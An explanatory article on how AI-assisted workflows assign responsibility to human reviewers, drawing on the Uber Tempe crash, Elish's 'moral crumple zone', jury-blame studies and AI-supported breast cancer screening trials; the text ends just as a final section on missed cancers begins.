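# How workflow design distributes responsibility between human operators and AI

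## What a workflow assigns to people and to AI

A workflow divides a job into steps and sets who does each one, in what order and with what information, and who approves the result. Organisations now give some of those steps to artificial intelligence, such as sorting medical scans before a radiologist opens them, scoring loan applicants, or writing the first draft of a police report. At some point, a person checks the output or signs it. That person is called the reviewer, or the operator if the AI controls a moving machine such as a car.

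Lawmakers and companies often treat the person overseeing an AI system as the safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But a system's design can give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, identifies this as the most critical way for oversight to go wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is then blamed for a failure they had little control over.

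### Five meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several senses, and people who argue about AI often switch between them. Many current lists of these senses go back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes four from him: being a cause of something, having the tasks and duties of a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A slightly different division helps in following a piece of work through an organisation: doing the task, having the authority to decide, owing an explanation, being legally liable, and deserving blame.

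Political scientists use "accountability" to mean owing an explanation. In the standard definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a superior, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. Liability is narrower and means legal exposure to damages, sanctions or punishment. Usage varies, however. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as part of accountability, while Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving resentment and blame. In Bovens's sense, a person can be accountable and entirely free of fault, because their explanation may justify their conduct.

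In an invented case, a bank refuses a woman a loan on an AI's advice, and each of the five falls to a different party. The AI did the task of assessing her by turning her records into a score. A credit officer had the authority to decide and could have overridden the score by approving the loan. The bank owes the woman an explanation. Her score was low because a credit agency had kept a debt on file that she had long since paid, and the agency bears the liability because a court orders it to compensate her. The bank's head of lending deserves the blame, if anyone does, because he had known for a year that the agency's records were out of date and had told the officers to follow the scores anyway.

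Software can fill only the first of these positions. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they argue that such systems are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. A program can therefore have tasks but no duties, and an inquiry into liability or blame must look beyond it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports a survey about AI-assisted bail decisions. Participants assigned the task, the authority and the obligation more to humans than to AI programs, but they assigned causal responsibility, blame and liability to both to a similar degree. Liability ratings were low, and the researchers suggest this may be because participants saw no need for compensation in a bail case. One survey in one setting is thin evidence, but it suggests that people may be willing to leave part of the blame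 with a machine, in which case nobody has to answer for that part.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered who decides when a loan is refused. A lender had refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

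On paper, the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that where a lender draws strongly on such a score, producing the score is already an automated decision, which EU data-protection law prohibits unless an exception applies. It left the German court to decide whether German law supplied an exception. The CJEU reasoned in part that if only the lender were treated as deciding, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, and the lender generally could not explain it because it did not have the information.

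A new consumer-credit directive will require lenders that assess creditworthiness by automated processing to provide human intervention if a consumer demands it. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Under Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, this intervention includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. A lender that buys its scores from an agency will have to get the explanation from the agency or another source.

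### Four arrangements, and what reaches the person

The usual terms for human oversight describe how closely a person is involved in the system's operation. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use three common labels: a human in command keeps the final authority, a human in the loop takes part in the decisions, and a human on the loop watches a system that runs by itself and steps in when necessary. These labels don't specify what the person sees. In one of the paper's examples, the human in the loop is a researcher who reviews the selections of a program that screens patients for a clinical trial. If the researcher sees only the selected patients, a suitable patient whom the program rejected stays out of the trial without the researcher knowing.

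Sorting workflows by what reaches the person gives four arrangements instead, and a loan desk could use any of them.

In first-pass filtering, the AI processes every case first, and its output determines which cases people review, or how closely. A lender's program might approve the strongest applications, refuse the weakest and send the rest to a credit officer. She sees those applications in full and can correct any errors in them, but she cannot correct a mistaken refusal by the program, however obvious, because she never receives the file. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a similar arrangement for reports of non-serious side effects in drug trials, where a program processes most reports alone and passes on those it cannot handle, for instance because their seriousness is in doubt. This safeguard depends on the program detecting the doubt. If it classifies a serious reaction as minor with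 full confidence, the report goes through without human review.

In second reading, a person and an AI each judge the same case, and a rule settles disagreements. Here the officer sees every application. If she commits to a view before she sees the score, she can catch any error that she would have recognised on her own. Errors she shares with the AI get past, because the two agree and nobody looks again. The choice of rule also matters. If disagreements go to a senior colleague, he sees a small set of disputed applications and none of the shared mistakes. If the score always prevails, the officer can spot an error and still be unable to stop it.

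In review of flagged outputs, a person examines only what the AI has marked and confirms or dismisses each mark. An investigator at the bank might get the applications that a program marks as possible fraud. She can catch false alarms, but she never sees a fraudulent application that the program failed to mark. This is similar to filtering, and the two can overlap, but the person answers a different question. The credit officer with the middle band decides whether to lend. The investigator decides whether the program was right to mark an application, so she starts with a reason to suspect fraud.

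A change of routine alone can change how a workplace divides work between people and AI. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that highlights suspect regions on head CT scans and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist who reads every scan and consults the highlights can still find a bleed that the tool missed. She can't if the hospital lets her open only the highlighted scans, even though the software and her job title are the same.

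With AI drafting, the AI writes the report, filing or code, and a person edits and approves it. Our credit officer gets a finished refusal letter. She can catch errors visible in the letter itself, such as a wrong name or two reasons that contradict each other. She will miss a false statement that reads well unless she checks the application. Omissions are even harder to catch because nothing in the letter points to them. If the draft ignores a note in which the applicant explained a gap in her earnings, the officer will notice only if she rereads the whole file, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

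AI agents, which carry out many steps without asking, combine several of these arrangements. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI secretary for the head of a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her mail, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and turning down minor requests, and passes on whatever needs her attention. If she approves every action, she loses the time she hoped to save. If she only occasionally reviews overall patterns, she may miss a reply that gave away unpublished work. They propose that she write the rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, and revise them after inspecting what it did. Her work then comes before and after the agent acts, and nobody checks most messages before they go out.

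### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone, and these can be applied to a person who was supposed to catch an error but missed it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes both. The first is that the person acted with enough freedom, which is commonly taken to mean that they could have done otherwise. The second is that they were aware of what they were doing, its moral significance and its likely consequences. Some philosophers also require that the person was aware of an alternative, and many require only that they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

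Ignorance does not always excuse people from blame. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she breaks an arm. John seems to have an excuse, but a much weaker one if he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread. Most philosophers would then say that his ignorance is blameworthy. Some say it is blameworthy only if he knew at the time that throwing the booklet away was wrong, a condition that would excuse many careless people. A reviewer who skips the training on a program's known weaknesses is in much the same position as John, unlike a reviewer whose employer never offered any training.

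Gaube and colleagues translate the two conditions into things one can check at a workplace. Monitoring needs information that is available in time and that the person can notice and interpret. Intervention needs authority, skill and willingness, and an action that is feasible given the effort and cost. Porter and colleagues add that a role is badly assigned if the person cannot practically fulfil it, or if it conflicts with their other duties. Put as questions about a particular reviewer, this comes to roughly the following:

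- How long does a proper check take, and how long does the schedule leave for each item?
- Can the reviewer open the underlying file, or only the AI's output? Do signs of an error show up before the decision takes effect?
- Does the reviewer know enough to recognise this kind of error, and do they ever find out which of their past judgements were wrong?
- Can they refuse or change the output on their own authority? What does it cost them to do so, in missed targets or in standing with their manager?

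A bad answer to any one of these makes a missed error weak evidence of carelessness.

Even with good answers, the reviewer may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, whatever the incentives. Gaube and colleagues note that people rely on mental shortcuts and are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that explanations of an AI's output do not guarantee that the person understands it or steps in reliably. They also mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Automation bias and these targets look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. A reviewer who approves quickly to meet a target would probably check more if the target were lowered, whereas one who has come to trust the machine might not. The organisation is well placed to foresee both problems, arguably better than the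 reviewer is.

Baum and colleagues take a stricter view on one point, arguing that a person who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. She can be accountable in this sense even if nobody turns out to deserve blame. Their argument seems reasonable for the head of the research group, who wrote the rules, but it gives much less reason to demand answers from a reviewer who had no say in how the system was set up.

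### An invented shift of 400 items

A workflow can put a reviewer's name on far more AI outputs than the reviewer has time to check and correct. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer receives 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift, and four of them (1%) are wrong. A full check takes ten minutes and always finds any error.

An eight-hour shift is 480 minutes, enough for 48 ten-minute checks without a break, or 12% of the 400 items. If the checks fall at random, the reviewer catches an average of 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 errors per shift, and about 3.5 go out. On roughly 60% of shifts, she catches none. Checking every item would take 4,000 minutes, more than eight shifts. The workflow still requires her sign-off on all 400, meaning that a named person must approve each output before it takes effect.

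A real reviewer might do better than this. She has an average of 72 seconds per item, which is long enough to catch gross mistakes at a glance, though every glance leaves less time for full checks. Experience may also help her choose which 48 items to open. The AI could also choose for her. If it marked 48 items that included three of the four errors, she would catch those three, but nobody would check the fourth. A second reviewer with the same workload, also checking at random, would raise the average number of errors caught only to about 0.9 out of four, assuming neither reviewer makes less effort because the other is checking too.

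Suppose one of the 352 unchecked items then harms someone. The reviewer could have caught that error only by leaving another item unchecked, and she could not have known which to choose, so it is hard to see how she could deserve blame for missing it. But she did know that she was approving work she had not checked. If her sign-off amounts to a claim that she had checked it, it is fair to ask why she made that claim, and her blame for signing then depends largely on whether she could have returned the 352 items unsigned and kept her job. The manager who set the workload could have calculated in advance that she would be able to check only 12% of the items.

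Liability need not follow this reasoning. The nearest human operator is often the easiest to sue, as Porter and colleagues note in discussing what lawyers call the liability sink, and in this workflow the reviewer's name is on every item.

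## The safety driver in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and she is the only person prosecutors charged over the death.

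The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent others. The NTSB does not assign fault, but its findings are detailed enough to show what Vasquez could have done and which tasks Uber had left to her.

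### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of a fixed test route, travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. She had methamphetamine in her blood, and the NTSB thought impaired judgement might explain why she walked out in front of an approaching car.

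NTSB investigators reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software had trouble predicting where she would go. It classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other" and based its prediction partly on that class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. The software also used the object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the class changed.

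| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
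| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her steady movement across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. Uber's designers had not programmed it to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, so it could predict a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian.

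At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The system gave no sound or light to alert the operator that the delay had begun.

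After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The limits already ruled out a stop, because braking that increases at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

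A camera inside the car recorded where the safety driver was looking. She looked down at the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before the impact and back at the road about one second before. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down there. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same street one lap earlier. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such use, and her streaming account had played a television show for the whole trip. Tempe police had concluded that she was watching an episode of *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

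### The safeguards Uber had taken away

The Volvo came from the factory with an automatic brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory brake on and no reaction from the driver, in 20 scenarios that varied Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

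Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator sat behind the wheel while another sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. Vasquez had started her training in the passenger-seat role and switched to working alone that October. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, the self-driving affiliate of General Motors, used two people per car. In the NTSB's view, removing the second operator left nobody else to watch for hazards or remind the driver of her duties, although a second checker does not always add as much as one would hope. The driver also had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet.

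Uber also did little to supervise its operators. It banned phone use at the wheel and could fire people for it, but supervisors rarely watched recordings from the inward-facing cameras, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and Uber fired nine and retrained the rest. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Arizona did little to make up for this. Its oversight committee for self-driving cars met only twice, and officials said the state had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

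When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed most of this. The factory brake stayed on, two people rode in each car, and a monitoring system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber had also cut its maximum test speed to 25 mph, so the changes do not prove that it could have run the original programme safely. But adding a second operator and regularly checking the video needed no new technology.

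### One prosecution

The NTSB named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its lack of measures against "automation complacency", Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means watching a machine less carefully than one should, typically because it rarely fails.

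Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from the prosecutor in Tempe's county, announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

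### Elish's moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to help protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they could barely control. She opens with the Tempe crash but develops the idea through two older accidents, looking mainly at how the press and the public assigned blame.

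The first is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

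Soon afterwards, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But she points out that other people designed the control room, the plant's managers kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and regulators neglected valve maintenance.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. Wings stall when they meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one of the pilots raised it. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back whenever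 a pilot began to correct the stall by lowering the nose.

The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them, but Elish found that American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. She attributes this partly to the rules, which counted an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Nobody certified how well the pilot and the autopilot worked together, so when the handover went wrong, only the pilot could have failed under those rules. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice at taking over.

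Elish thinks some automated systems don't produce a moral crumple zone. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A software error made the screen show that a dose had not been delivered when it had, so technicians repeated it. The press reported the overdoses as a computer mistake. She suggests three reasons the technicians escaped blame: the accidents became public only after long inquiries, the technicians could detect the malfunction only from patients' complaints of pain, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended.

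The Tempe crash differs from the Therac-25 on all of these points. It made the news immediately, and within days the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. A video showed the driver looking down. The car's equipment had reported no faults, because the software had followed its flawed design. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. In such cases, an inquiry that looks only for a broken part will tend to blame the operator.

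A scapegoat is usually someone whom others choose to blame to protect themselves. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, through a certification rule, a badly designed control panel or a job description, and the blame would fall on whoever was operating the system. It also differs from a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described in 1996 how computing obscures accountability, for instance because so many people contribute to a system. Elish focuses on what happens next, when the operator takes the blame. This can happen even without a true gap. At Uber, identifiable people decided to remove the second operator and to leave the recordings largely unwatched, so blaming Vasquez alone would overlook people who could fairly be asked to answer for those decisions.

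### How much of the blame was hers?

There is a good case that Vasquez deserved much of the blame. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was 243 feet away, Herzberg was just entering the next lane, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, her training had covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and she knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. She therefore had both the control and the knowledge that blame usually requires. She had also chosen to stream a programme, which is different from having her mind wander during a dull task, while the pilots of Flight 447 and the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs.

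The opposing argument is that Vasquez's lapse was predictable and partly a product of the job Uber had given her. The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also noted that people miss more failures when failures are rare, so an improving system makes the monitor's job harder. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. Its managers knew that some operators used their phones, yet they relied on the attention of one person, working alone at night, as the main protection against a crash the software could not handle.

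A more conscientious driver might well have hit Herzberg too. She could have kept her phone in her bag but looked down for two seconds as the car left the curve to record an event on the tablet, as her instructions allowed when conditions seemed safe. That glance would have used up the 1.9 seconds. Even if she had seen Herzberg in time, she would have had to judge whether the software was about to react, because Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. This driver would fit Elish's concept almost perfectly.

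Vasquez fits the term less well, because she had more control in those seconds than it suggests. It seems right to blame her for watching a programme when other people's lives depended on her attention. The claim that the death was mainly her doing is weaker. Her distraction was fatal because Uber had turned off one braking system, restricted the other and removed the person beside her, and she had no say in those decisions. The criminal case shows the misplaced part of the blame most clearly, since she was the only defendant. Uber paid a settlement and closed its Tempe operation, but none of its managers had to defend their decisions at a criminal trial.

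### Fumble bias

The outcome in Tempe could have been peculiar to one case with an unusually damaging video. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the legal scholar Joseph Avery tested whether ordinary people tend to blame the human in such situations. Adults eligible for jury service assigned fault in invented cases where a machine had handed control or a decision to a person and harm followed. One set of cases involved an accident with a semi-autonomous car, and the other involved a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm's help.

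Participants put most of the fault on the person and less on the machine, its developers and the company responsible for it, even when the handover left the person probably unable to meet any reasonable standard of care. Avery calls this "fumble bias". The pattern was the same whether he asked about blame, legal liability, moral failure or proximate cause, the legal test of whether an act is connected closely enough to a harm for someone to be liable. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally, so the handover alone does not explain the result.

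Avery suspects that people assigning blame look for someone capable of moral conduct. His participants assigned more fault to a party the more moral capacity they saw in it, although this correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. In a further study, teaching people about the problems with handovers seemed to reduce the bias somewhat. By contrast, participants in the survey on AI-assisted bail decisions in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* blamed humans and AI programs to a similar degree. The handover may explain the difference, because it gives the person a last chance to prevent the harm, at least in theory.

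The experiments don't settle whether people blamed Vasquez too much. Avery describes Tempe as a case in which the software handed over control at the last second. The alert did come far too late to be of use, but Uber had told Vasquez to watch the road throughout, and the evidence against her concerns the seconds before any alert. The experiments do suggest that a jury might have been hard on an attentive driver too.

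### When the software narrows the choices

Avery's participants judged other people, whereas Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible overseers themselves feel when an AI limits what they can do. Their 274 participants watched videos from a self-flying delivery drone as it ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

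In the first nine situations, the AI always left the safe action available. Participants with a single option crashed the drone less often and decided faster than everyone else. This was almost inevitable, since they could hardly go wrong unless they rejected the safe action or ran out of time. More surprisingly, removing two or four of the unsafe options made no significant difference to accuracy, so in this experiment the AI's restrictions made flights measurably safer only when they left participants no real decision.

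The tenth situation always ended in a crash, and participants then rated how much they agreed that they were responsible for it. Those with one option felt significantly less responsible than the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options. Ratings of the AI developer's responsibility did not change across the groups, so participants with one option did not simply shift responsibility to the developer.

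Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening a person's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. Their study was a simulation with no real consequences, and most of the participants probably had little experience with drones. Every action in the last situation led to a crash, so participants with six options were no more able to prevent it than participants with one, but they still felt more responsible. They seem to have responded to the appearance of a choice. The researchers warn that designers may be tempted to offer overseers "pseudo-choices", options that could not change the outcome, and argue that such oversight should not satisfy a legal requirement such as the one in the EU's AI Act.

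## Breast cancer screening with AI as sorter, second reader and prompt

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Many countries are short of breast radiologists and AI can now do part of the second reader's work, so programmes have a reason to cut back from two people to one, as Uber did in its test cars. Unlike Uber, they have tried the change in large studies first, and the results are mostly good. Every programme still misses some cancers, and how it uses AI affects how many people looked at those mammograms and what they knew when they called them normal.

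### Double reading without AI

In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's four images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as an ultrasound, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader can see what the first one concluded, and either may refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe this process in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Other programmes use arbitration, in which a third reader typically settles the disagreement.

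A second reader finds few additional cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, while screening programmes find roughly five or six per 1,000 overall. Even with two readers, German screening detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

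An interval cancer can occur without any mistake by the reader, because some tumours grow quickly after the scan and others leave no visible sign on it. To check whether a reader missed something, radiologists re-examine the earlier scan and class it as a true negative, as showing minimal signs or as a false negative. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did this for 429 women in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* In such studies, about 20–30% of the earlier scans show highly suspicious signs. This share may overstate what a careful reader should have caught, because the reviewers know that a cancer followed, which makes the signs easier to see.

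### Sorting scans into one or two readings

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, enrolled 105,934 women in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned half to ordinary double reading. For the other half, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. This is a mild form of first-pass filtering, because a radiologist still reads every scan and the AI score determines only whether a second one does.

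The radiologists knew each scan's score while they read it. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. The trial's designers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans, knowing that cancer was rare among them, and to miss fewer cancers on high-scoring scans, knowing that it was common there.

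However, readers did not always follow the software. Transpara flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans as extra high risk, and readers were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that readers recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group and almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765). Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. However, most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not rise.

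Interval cancers are a better test, because they show what screening failed to find. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or about 82 women against 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented this as a 12% reduction. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial did rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit its designers had set beforehand. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, and that difference is much less likely to be chance.

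### AI in place of one reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm, examined a bigger change, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. Two radiologists and an AI program read the scans of about 55,000 women, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading. A scan with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers compare what two radiologists found with what one radiologist and the AI would have found.

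According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). They also recalled slightly fewer women. The senior author, Fredrik Strand, concluded that AI "now has the ability to assist and replace radiologist reads", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. But the AI did not replace a human reader for any woman in the study. The radiologists knew that a colleague was reading too, so the study could not show how they would behave if they were paired only with the AI.

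The consensus conference matters more in this design than in the others, because the AI's flag helps a woman only if the radiologists there agree with it. They will sometimes have good reason to disagree. In *The future of AI in breast screening*, an interview published by Ireland's health service (HSE), Gerald Lip points out that radiologists can recognise an anomaly that has been stable for years or has already been biopsied, while the AI may not have this information. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) therefore included the arbitration step in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

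### A prompt after the radiologist has decided

The German study, PRAIM, kept both radiologists and gave them an AI-supported viewer called Vara MG. The viewer tags the scans that the AI rates least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. These made up 59% of the scans in the AI group. The viewer also has a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% of scans rated most suspicious. The radiologist first reads such a scan without seeing the AI's assessment. If she calls it normal, the viewer shows an alert, marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. She can then change her assessment or keep it. The safety net is a form of second reading in which the radiologist reviews her own disagreement with the AI.

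PRAIM covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023. With AI, the radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower. These estimates are less reliable than MASAI's because the radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used the viewer to read the scans that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, so the scans read without AI contained more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and several further checks gave similar results.

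The study's counts for the safety net in the AI group run as follows:

| Step | Scans |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist called it normal, and the prompt appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of them without a prompt. The outcomes for the women behind the 1,156 prompts that radiologists rejected are a more important unknown. Only about one in five accepted prompts led to a cancer diagnosis, so most rejections were probably right, but some may have been missed chances to find a cancer early. The researchers plan to check this with two to three years of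 follow-up.

### One missed cancer under each design

Suppose a woman's mammogram faintly shows a small tumour. She gets a letter with a normal result and finds a lump a year later. In each version below, the readers missed a tumour they could have caught.

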